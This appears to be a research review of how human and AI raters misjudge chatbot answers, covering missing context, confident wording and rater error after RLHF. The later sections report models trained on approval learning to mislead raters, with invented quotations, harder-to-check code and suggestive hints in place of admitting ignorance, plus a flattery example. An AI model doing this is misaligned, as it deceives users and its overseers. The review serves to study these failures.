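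Raters who saw the context also had to mark whether each response satisfied each of the follow-up answers before choosing. Working through a checklist could make people read more carefully even if it contained nothing new. Malaviya and colleagues found that explanations for the choices mentioned surface features such as style and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often when context was available. Some of the votes Claude lost could therefore have been votes for its style. A control group could test this by working through a checklist that applied to any user, such as whether the response was accurate and complete.

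### Which user the rater has in mind

A good rating given without context isn't necessarily inflated. Suppose 70% of people who ask about coffee are healthy, and a response listing its benefits deserves a reward of 1 for them. The other 30% have a condition that coffee makes worse, and for them the response deserves −2. Its average value is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A rater who considered both groups would give it about 0.1 without knowing which group the user belonged to, but a rater who assumed the user was healthy would give it 1, which is 0.9 too high.

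Malaviya and colleagues found some signs that models' default responses suit particular kinds of user. When Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's responses would be to different people, it gave higher ratings for users from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings of a small sample correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the income result is the least reliable.

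Most of the human raters in these experiments came from the United States and Britain. If people tend to picture a user like themselves, raters from the groups that default responses already suit will find little missing. Ratings would then be most inflated for the users the raters resemble least. Malaviya and colleagues didn't test this, but researchers could easily ask raters to describe the user they had in mind in most rating tasks.

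### How much context improves agreement

Malaviya and colleagues also report that context made raters agree more. Agreement among human raters rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. That was the 8.7-point increase for Claude and Llama when both raters and models had the context. None of the increases among human raters was significant when the responses stayed the same. All six increases among autoraters were significant.

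These agreement figures should be compared with what guessing would produce. The score is the average share of raters who made the most popular choice in each comparison. When two out of three raters agree, the score is 67%, so it can't be very low. Three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would average 75%, or 63% if they also chose ties a third of the time. The human raters scored between 66% and 71% without context and between 71% and 76% with it, which is not far from guessing. For five autoraters that never chose ties, guessing would give 69%. They scored between 64% and 73% without context and between 75% and 81% when only the autoraters had it, so their improvement is more convincing.

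Research on machine translation gives another reason not to rely on agreement between raters. In *On the Same Page?*, Castilho (2020) had five professional translators score translations either as isolated sentences or as whole documents. When they judged how much of the meaning a translation had kept, their agreement (κ) was 0.04 and 0.34 for the two sets of sentences, and 0.01 and −0.12 for the two sets of documents. Yet in an earlier survey that Castilho describes, over a third of sentences needed outside context to be translated properly. Raters can agree about an isolated sentence because they are all missing the same information. Raters who give a whole document a single score must also weigh many small faults against one another, and they may do so differently.

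In *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021), translators scored one sentence at a time with the full text in view. They found this easier and less tiring than scoring isolated sentences. After scoring isolated sentences, they gave an average of 5.12 out of 6 to the statement that they could have been more accurate with the full text. (The printed scale labels 6 "strongly disagree", but Castilho's summary of the results makes sense only if 6 meant agreement.) Raters of AI answers could also score one answer at a time while being able to look back at the conversation.

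### How autoraters handle missing context

Autoraters changed their choices more than people did. When only the raters had context, the autoraters switched their preference from Gemini to GPT-4o and from Gemma to Jamba, although the responses had not changed. Human raters kept the same order for all three pairs. Autoraters also almost stopped choosing ties, while people chose them more often for two of the three pairs.

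Some of this probably comes from the instructions. Without context, the autoraters only had to say which response was better. With context, they had to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that satisfied more of them. Counting this way will nearly always turn up a difference, even one that a person would think too small to matter. The experiment therefore can't show whether autoraters had been assuming more about the user than people had. Its autoraters, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current models.

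Extra text alone probably doesn't explain the change. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested autoraters that decide whether requests and responses are safe, and gave them irrelevant information along with each request. Most performed about as well as they did without it. But Malaviya and colleagues had no such control, and extra text might disrupt a comparison of two long answers more easily than a safety label.

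An autorater also needs to detect when a response accepts an unjustified assumption. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares how well 14 language models judge whether language suits its context with how well they produce such language. One test used questions that contain a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer rejects the assumption. GPT-4o did this in 38% of its own answers to one set of German political questions. When it judged whether answers had rejected the assumption, it matched human labels 63% of the time, even though the researchers had told it what the false assumption was, which an ordinary autorater would have to work out.

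GPT-4o tended to misjudge the same questions it answered badly. Its own answer was good on 61% of the questions it judged correctly, but on only 5% of those it judged wrongly. Working backwards, it judged correctly on about 95% of the questions it answered well and about 40% of those it answered badly. If this holds for autoraters generally, they will be worst at catching the assumptions they would make themselves, which is a concern for a company that uses one model to train a similar one.

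Newer models sometimes showed the opposite weakness. In another test, models had to choose "the sun" over "a sun" where the context called for it, and make similar choices between other small words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but judged only 86% and 82% of finished sentences correctly. Repair would produce this pattern if the models' mistakes were accepting bad sentences, but the overall scores also include good sentences that the models rejected. Sieker and Zarrieß did not test implicature, so their results bear on repair only indirectly.

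### What a paired comparison can hide

Siro and colleagues found clearly inflated ratings without context, while the human votes on GPT-4o and Gemini in Malaviya's experiment hardly moved. The two experiments differ in many ways, but Siro's raters judged each reply on its own, while Malaviya's chose between two responses. That difference would produce this pattern even if raters made the same assumptions in both experiments.

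One query in Malaviya's study came from someone making pumpkin pie for the first time. Suppose this user can't eat gluten and two models both suggest a wheat crust. A rater who doesn't know about the gluten gives the recipes four and three out of five, while a rater who does know gives them two and one. The absolute scores show that the first rater's assumption that the user can eat wheat added two points to each recipe. In a paired comparison, those points cancel out, just as a lenient rater's bonus does. Both raters choose the same recipe, and the result doesn't show that neither recipe is any use to this user.

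*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) mentions the same limitation in machine translation. Raters agree more when asked which of two translations is better than when asked to score them, but their choice doesn't show how far either falls short of a perfect translation. With absolute scores, one rater's four may be another's three, so researchers often standardise each rater's scores. If a rater makes the same generous assumption about every answer, standardising could also remove some of the inflation that researchers want to measure.

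Paired comparisons reveal the effect when hiding the context helps one answer more than the other. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to choose between a human and a machine translation of Chinese news. When the translators saw isolated sentences, they judged the machine's version more faithful 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, the machine's share fell to 37.0% and the human's rose to 52.0%. The machine had translated each sentence separately. In one article, it gave the same app three different names, which a rater who saw only one of those sentences could not have noticed. Whole articles also give raters more material to compare, which would make any real difference in quality easier to see, so context may not explain the entire change.

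*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which a machine translation system translated an event's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who reads only the second sentence in English might reasonably assume that Hong Kong has a python festival.

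Inflated ratings do little harm to training when every answer makes the same assumption, because the inflation cancels out. They do more harm when one of the answers is a question. Suppose that 80% of people who ask about pumpkin pie can eat wheat, and that a standard recipe deserves a reward of 2 for them and −2 for everyone else, for an average of 1.2. Asking "Do you have any dietary restrictions?" takes the user a moment and is worth 1.4 to everyone. Raters should prefer the recipe 45% of the time. But raters who assume that the user can eat wheat give the recipe 2 and prefer it 65% of the time, so training on their preferences would teach the model to guess when it should ask.

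Some developers instruct autoraters to correct for this. Under the instructions for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an autorater to compare models, a request for clarification counts as more helpful than an answer based on assumptions whenever the question is ambiguous. The instructions appear in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They could help with the pie question if the autorater notices that it leaves something out.

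A rater without the context may not notice that a question is ambiguous if one reading seems obvious. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the researchers checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a reference answer for each question, and disagreed with one. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the person behind it supposedly wanted to know who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model being graded answered about the characters instead, and Gemini ignored the reference and marked the answer correct. The researchers found the answer hard to fault because it made clear which question it was answering. They point out that a real user might have seen at once that the model had misunderstood and asked again.

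## Confident wording and the factual errors that raters miss

A rater who can see the whole conversation may still not know whether an answer is true. Looking things up takes time, so the rater may go by how the answer sounds. "The 7:15 gets in at 8:40" sounds like something the speaker has checked, while "I think the 7:15 gets in at about 8:40" does not. If the train arrives at 9:20, both replies are wrong, but the second warns the user that it might be. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters are more likely to miss a mistake when the answer sounds confident.

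### Overall scores and separate error marks

"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" reports how crowd workers rated 900 product descriptions, answers to how-to questions and summaries of news articles. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition, irrelevance or refusal of a reasonable request.

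Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered a text's overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies, where a text misrepresents information in the request, lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in under 1% of texts, too few to learn much about them.

Factual errors may have had little effect on overall scores for several reasons. The people giving the scores may have noticed the errors and not minded, or missed them, since nobody had told them to check facts. The error marks may also have been unreliable, which would make any link with the scores look weaker than it is. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters agreed at 0.94 about refusals but only 0.64 about factual errors.

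Raters also found it hard to judge facts separately from a text's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a text with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters rightly marked the misplaced text down for relevance, but they also marked it as false and self-contradictory more often, although the mismatch did not make it any less true. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression influences judgments about particular qualities.

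### Changing the tone of an answer

For the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that changed how the models wrote. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. A third was to use simple words, as if writing for a child, and a fourth was to use long words and technical terms. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the resulting 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

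The crowd workers who marked errors had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair of answers. This estimate comes from their pay, which was 60p per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowd | Repetition, researchers |
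|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

The percentages exclude refusals. In cautious answers, the crowd marked more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did, but in assertive answers it marked less than a tenth as many. The crowd thought the assertive answers were more accurate than the cautious ones, while the researchers found they were less accurate.

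The researchers' percentages come from a small sample and correspond to 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in nine, so the assertive answers may not have been less accurate. The fall in the crowd's marks, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is more reliable because the crowd judged the full set of answers. Even if the true error rates were equal, something other than the facts would have influenced the crowd.

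It is less clear that the confident wording caused raters to miss errors. The cautious instruction also changed the content of the models' answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. The researchers judged 15% of the cautious answers irrelevant in some way, compared with 5% of the assertive ones. Given the halo effect, some raters may have marked cautious answers as false because they were unhelpful.

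The published rates also don't show whether the crowd and the researchers marked the same answers as wrong. Raters may have been better at finding errors in cautious answers, or just more willing to call them wrong, as people were when experimenters warned them about questions like the one about Moses. The researchers who did the careful marking had predicted the result, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

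All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. Raters may still behave the same way, but this needs testing on current answers, in which errors are rarer and probably harder to spot.

### Crediting the model with evidence

Grice's maxim of Quality is one possible explanation for the crowd's marks. Raters may have taken an unhedged statement as a sign that the model had evidence, and so seen less need to check it.

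The inference is reasonable if the speaker hedges when unsure. Suppose that 60% of a careful writer's answers are right, and that the writer hedges 10% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. An unhedged answer is then right with probability

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66,

or about 82%. Now suppose that a model is also right 60% of the time but hedges 5% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. Its unhedged answers are right only 60% of the time. A rater who reads the model as if it were the careful writer overestimates its reliability by 22 percentage points.

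A simpler explanation is that people enjoy confident prose, or find it persuasive, without inferring anything about evidence. Raters' scores for assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity correlated with quality at 0.53.

The evidence in the table is mixed. If an agreeable style makes raters less critical in general, they should also miss errors that have nothing to do with evidence. Repetition is one such error, because even a well-informed writer can repeat a point. The crowd marked 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. Grice's maxim can't explain that gap, but a halo effect or careless reading could.

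The results for complex language favour the Gricean explanation. Complex answers sound educated, and the crowd missed most of the repetition in them. Yet complexity made little difference to whether raters noticed false statements. The crowd marked about a quarter as many factual errors as the researchers did in complex answers, and about a fifth as many in simple ones. Confidence did make a difference, as we would expect if raters were drawing conclusions about the model's evidence. Neither comparison is strong, because the researchers found only six repetitive answers in the assertive group and nine in the complex one.

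The experiment also mixed the two explanations, because the assertive instruction asked for persuasive writing and the crowd rated assertiveness by answering how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. A cleaner test would keep the confident wording but remove its value as evidence, for example by telling half the raters that the model had no access to a timetable. This notice should make raters more critical if they had been crediting the model with having checked, and matter less if they simply liked the tone. Hosking and colleagues did not run such a test or ask raters whether the answer cited a source.

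### ChatGPT's answers to programming questions

Raters who can test an answer still miss errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They used the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, and 52% of its answers contained incorrect information. This figure, too, comes from a model that few people would now choose for programming.

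Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers to up to eight of the questions. They did not know which was which, though they guessed correctly about 81% of the time. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the original page or ask ChatGPT. Each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, with two answers per question, so they spent around two minutes on each answer. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

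The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because ChatGPT got five of the eight questions wrong, and about 63% of its answers picked at random would also have been wrong.

Seven programmers said they missed errors because ChatGPT's answers were comprehensive and easy to read, with explanations that seemed logical and insightful. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, and two mentioned how human the answers sounded. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between missing errors and unfamiliarity with the topic, but with 12 people in the test, they could easily have missed one. The programmers gave these reasons after learning they had been wrong, and people are not always good at identifying what influenced them.

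Kabir and colleagues also counted words in 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT used 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than the human writers did, but it didn't use more words of certainty, such as "always". It used 24% more words like "because". If its answers sounded confident, then, it was more because they left out doubts and gave reasons than because they claimed certainty. A programmer who accepts a bad reason has missed an error in the text, while one who assumes the code works because the explanation is fluent has inferred something that isn't in the text.

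### Plain statements, hedges and words of certainty

The two explanations make different predictions about phrases like "I'm certain". On Grice's account, listeners already infer from a plain statement that the speaker has evidence, so "I'm certain" should add little, while "I'm not sure" should cancel that inference. If people simply like confident language, "I'm certain" should make an answer more attractive than a plain statement would.

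Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities or look the answers up. The participants saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's", so they could not judge whether the city was right. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. This is what Grice's account predicts, although people who see only an opening phrase are bound to give it a lot of weight.

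Zhou and colleagues also examined four preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.9% of rejected texts and 2.7% of chosen ones. So the raters seem to have disliked hedging without preferring expressions of certainty.

Raters' dislike of doubt can be reasonable. In the same study, models' answers to multiple-choice questions were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they hedged, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would do well to prefer the confident answer. The preference data contain no measure of accuracy, so they can't show how much of the penalty for hedging was deserved.

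Readers' treatment of hedges also varies with the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers a similar task. On average, people relied on strongly confident answers 65% of the time, and on plain ones even more often. Japanese-English bilinguals were more willing to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a Japanese hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. The participants seem to have allowed for this, which suggests they were inferring what the speaker knew and not only reacting to a hesitant tone. But they also relied more on confident answers in Japanese, so greater trust in Japanese answers overall may explain some of the difference.

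### Studies of confidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports the claim that signs of confidence make answers seem more accurate, but the effect can be small. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and was either right or badly wrong. In the wrong physics answer, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, usually a label or a percentage below the answer.

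| | Average rating of accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Incorrect answer | 3.62 |

A label indicating high confidence raised ratings as much as correctness did, mainly because correctness had so little effect. This result helps separate the two explanations because a label leaves the prose unchanged. People who rated an answer higher because of the label must have been responding to it as information about the answer, rather than to the writing style.

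Warren and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight users, one of whom described almost exactly the inference that Grice's maxim predicts. She said high confidence meant that "you double-checked, you verified", so she would not need to. Others took confidence to mean the probability that the answer was right, or how closely it followed its source. We can't tell from one person's remark how common the inference is, but researchers could ask raters the same question.

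Hedges can also help people reject wrong answers, if they are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions to a joint task, but only 34% when the researchers added hedges to exactly those contributions. People also judged the hedged contributions less likely to be correct. When the AI placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct contributions, and the fall in acceptance was no longer statistically significant. The researchers never added their own hedges to correct contributions, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have penalised those unfairly.

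Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback and 21% of the time when they got feedback after each conversation. A one-line hint that stated an answer was much less persuasive than a conversation, so people were not responding only to the AI's assertion. The conversations contained flattery, which was associated with successful persuasion, but they also contained arguments, which a listener could take as evidence. Raters seldom learn whether an answer was true, so their situation is closer to the condition without feedback.

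The evidence that raters punish hedging is more mixed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that people gave to 21 models in late 2023. A typical increase in cautious phrases changed ratings by only 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered ratings by 2.1 points, while greater length raised them by 5.6. People also judged longer answers to be more factual. The cautious phrases included warnings and caveats, which differ from admitting doubt about a fact, but the result suggests that some of the apparent dislike of cautious answers is a dislike of unhelpful ones.

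None of these studies repeats Hosking and colleagues' comparison between crowd marks and careful checks, so any estimate of the effect on training has to use the old figures. Suppose two answers contain the same factual error, one stated flatly and the other with a hedge. If the crowd's marks were all correct, raters notice the error 9% of the time in the flat answer and 57% in the hedged one. If noticing it lowers an answer's reward by two points, and raters notice the errors in the two answers independently, they will prefer the flat answer 68% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a hedge in one answer may prompt the rater to check the same claim in the other.

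All the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to a wrong answer with one, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did, so training may increase the use of complex language more than human ratings alone would suggest.

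Autoraters do not always share the preference for confident answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Many of these hedges were "suggests" or "suggesting", which often introduce an interpretation of an image, such as a person's mood based on their expression. The autorater may therefore have been rewarding the extra interpretation rather than the doubt.

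## Rater error after a model is trained on human approval

In most of the experiments so far, people read a fixed set of answers. RLHF changes the answers in response to the ratings, so if raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, training may make that mistake more common and the raters less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers a model gave before and after this training.

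### Reading questions and programming problems

In the first task, a model answered two-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and wrote an argument for each answer it chose. Raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise.

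In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own inputs. They earned $9 for a correct judgment given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

Raters gave their confidence that the model was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The pay for programming encouraged guessing, because a student with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 from claiming full confidence but only $2 from admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. The pay was the same for both versions of the model, so it can't easily explain a change between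 them. However, an approval doesn't always mean the answer convinced the rater.

Wen and colleagues trained small, now outdated models in three separate runs, and none of the rewards measured correctness directly. Two runs were on a reading task. One used a general reward model fitted to the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, and the other used a task-specific reward model fitted to people's judgments of arguments about passages. The third run, on programming, rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward correlated with raters' judgments at 0.59, almost as well as raters' judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

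### Four measures of the answers and the raters

Wen and colleagues measured four things:

- Correctness is the share of answers that are right. A program counts as right only if it passes all of its problem's tests, of which there are 34 on average.
- Human approval is the share of answers that raters accept.
- Evaluation error is the share of answers that raters misjudge, by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one.
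- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct.

An invented set of 100 answers shows how approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 35 | 35 |
| Right answers rejected | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 18 |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
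| Human approval | 55% | 67% |
| Evaluation error | 35% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |

A company that saw only the approval figures would think that the model had improved by 12 points.

The real results look much the same. Each run used 250 questions, and raters didn't know which version of the model had written each answer.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
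|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | down 1.8 points | little change | little change |
| Human approval | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluation error | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only the questions that both versions got wrong, so that easier or harder questions can't explain the change.

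Almost all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Approval counts the right and wrong answers that raters accepted, while evaluation error counts the right answers they rejected and the wrong answers they accepted. Subtracting error from approval therefore leaves right answers accepted minus right answers rejected. In the programming run, approval and error both rose by about 14 points, so raters accepted no more of the right programs than before. The same is true of the general reward after adjusting for the small fall in correctness. With the task-specific reward, error rose by nearly 10 points more than approval, so raters accepted about five fewer right answers per hundred answers graded.

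This counts against leniency and a more attractive style as explanations, because both should have raised approval of right answers as well as wrong ones. Raters weren't trying less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The remaining explanations are missed errors and repair.

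### How the answers changed

Wen and colleagues published examples of the arguments with raters' written reasons. Some of the changes only made checking harder, while others may have left gaps for raters to fill in.

Both versions of the reading model invented quotations from the passage, but the trained version's were more convincing. A rater who believes an invented quotation has missed an error in the answer's text. Sometimes, though, the quotation doesn't support the answer even if it is genuine. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that this would give publishers more money, and quoted estimates of how much open access would add to the British and American economies. The printed part of the argument doesn't explain why a gain for the economy would mean more income for publishers. The rater agreed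 that the statistics showed the answer was correct, and so may have supplied the missing link.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. Removing the contradiction takes away a sign that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't leave a gap for raters to fill by inference.

The clearest possible case of repair involves a question about whether the robots in a story felt protective or neutral towards humans. The trained model wrongly chose neutral. Its argument, as printed in the paper, is only a quotation describing walking machines as regular, predictable and incapable of anything but obedience. Wen and colleagues report that the rater called this "relevant and logical" and explained that robots are programmed to do a task, "not to have feelings". The quotation doesn't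 mention feelings. The rater supplied the step from obedience to neutrality, then judged the argument logical. However, the rater also had the story and might have taken the idea from there.

Another rater noticed a gap in the answer and approved it anyway. The trained model argued that some journals use "green" open access because authors can pay to publish there, and that others use "gold" because authors must pay, but it defined neither term. The rater found the logic reasonable and gave it 75% confidence, adding that "green and gold OA practices need to be defined". The rater gave the model the benefit of the doubt, much as some of Siro's raters may have done with the film recommendations.

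After training, the programs changed in ways that mostly made them harder to check. They had fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job, and fewer of the obvious bugs that raters look for first. In one example, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but raters easily found its fault because it was in a separate function called "check". The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. The rater made this mistake by generalising from too few tests, without reading anything into the code. Raters who can't follow a program might also wrongly assume that its complicated parts handle certain cases, but no rater mentions this in the printed reasons.

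These examples can't show how much of the extra approval came from repair. Wen and colleagues chose them to illustrate how the model misled people. They also didn't ask raters what each argument had stated, which would have helped separate repair from missed errors.

### From supplied content to training

If raters give an answer credit for content they inferred themselves, training will reward answers that prompt such inferences. This matters most when the model doesn't have the missing content, because it can still write an answer that hints at it.

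Suppose a user asks when the 7:15 to Leeds arrives and the model doesn't know. It could admit this, which earns a reward of 0.3 because the user then knows to look the time up. Or it could hint at an early arrival by writing "The 7:15 is a popular choice", which earns 0 as written. Raters who judge only what the text says will prefer the admission 57% of the time, and training will favour it. If raters instead infer that the train arrives early, they will give the hint a reward of 1 and prefer it 67% of the time. Training on their preferences with β at 0.5 would make a model that initially wrote the two replies equally often write the hint about four times as often as the admission.

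Stating the correct time could still be rated higher than either, so a model that knows the time has a reason to give it. The training damages the answers the model gives when it doesn't know. If the company then collects new ratings, many comparisons will be between two hints, and raters will prefer the one that more strongly suggests an early arrival. Each round can make the hints more persuasive without teaching the model anything about trains. Raters could stop this by learning that the model hints when it doesn't know, but they rarely get the kind of feedback that made the builders wary of Lisa's gaps.

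Wen and colleagues tested only part of this loop. They fixed the rewards before training began and collected no new ratings during it. In the programming run, the reward came from automatic tests, so the model can't have learned from raters crediting code that wasn't there. The two reward models for reading could have learned the same error from the human judgments used to train them, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

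There is better evidence that training on approval can go wrong in general. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". But that was flattery, which people may reward for what it says rather than for what they infer from it.

### Objections to the experiment

Three minutes is very little time to read the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Someone reading at 250 words a minute would get through a fifth of one. The correct answers in QuALITY come from people who had no time limit, so patient readers can find the errors. Wen and colleagues reply that people who rate chatbots often spend only a minute or so. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase in errors on its own. But it could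 make the increase larger, since a convincing quotation from the trained model does little to mislead a rater who has time to look it up. Nobody varied the limit, so the size of the increase with careful raters is unknown.

Rater error also depends on the reward used in training. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less. The reading model's arguments were unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. So training doesn't have to mislead raters if the reward depends on whether answers are correct. For open-ended questions, though, developers seldom have such a reward.

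The most serious objection is that the training was faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reading model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. The model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models lacked the information to check its answers, so training could only make its arguments sound more convincing.

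Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward. Their first attempt used the original setup and gave similar results. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy to about 70%, instead of leaving it near the 50% expected from guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They repeated only one of the three runs and didn't collect human ratings. The programming run had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

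*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique, includes Wen's reply. Wen says the reward model was deliberately not given the passage, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that common training software often shortens texts. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard.

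The critics seem right that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but their objection weakens the human results less. The raters did have the passage, and they accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, however it came to write them. The flaw is even informative about repair, because a reward model without the passage, much like a rater without the conversation, can reward an argument for sounding well supported but can't check whether the support exists.

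### Raters with AI help

An AI critic, which lists an answer's faults for the rater, could help with the problem of repair by pointing out what the answer leaves out. For the train reply, it would only need to write, "This gives no arrival time."

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an encouraging early experiment in which raters found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw AI critiques than they did alone. But finding more flaws may not improve a rater's judgment if some are minor or made up by the critic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI critic CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

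Jain and colleagues also ran experiments at Google DeepMind in which raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided raters. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, judging 71.3% correctly against the AI's 60.5%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

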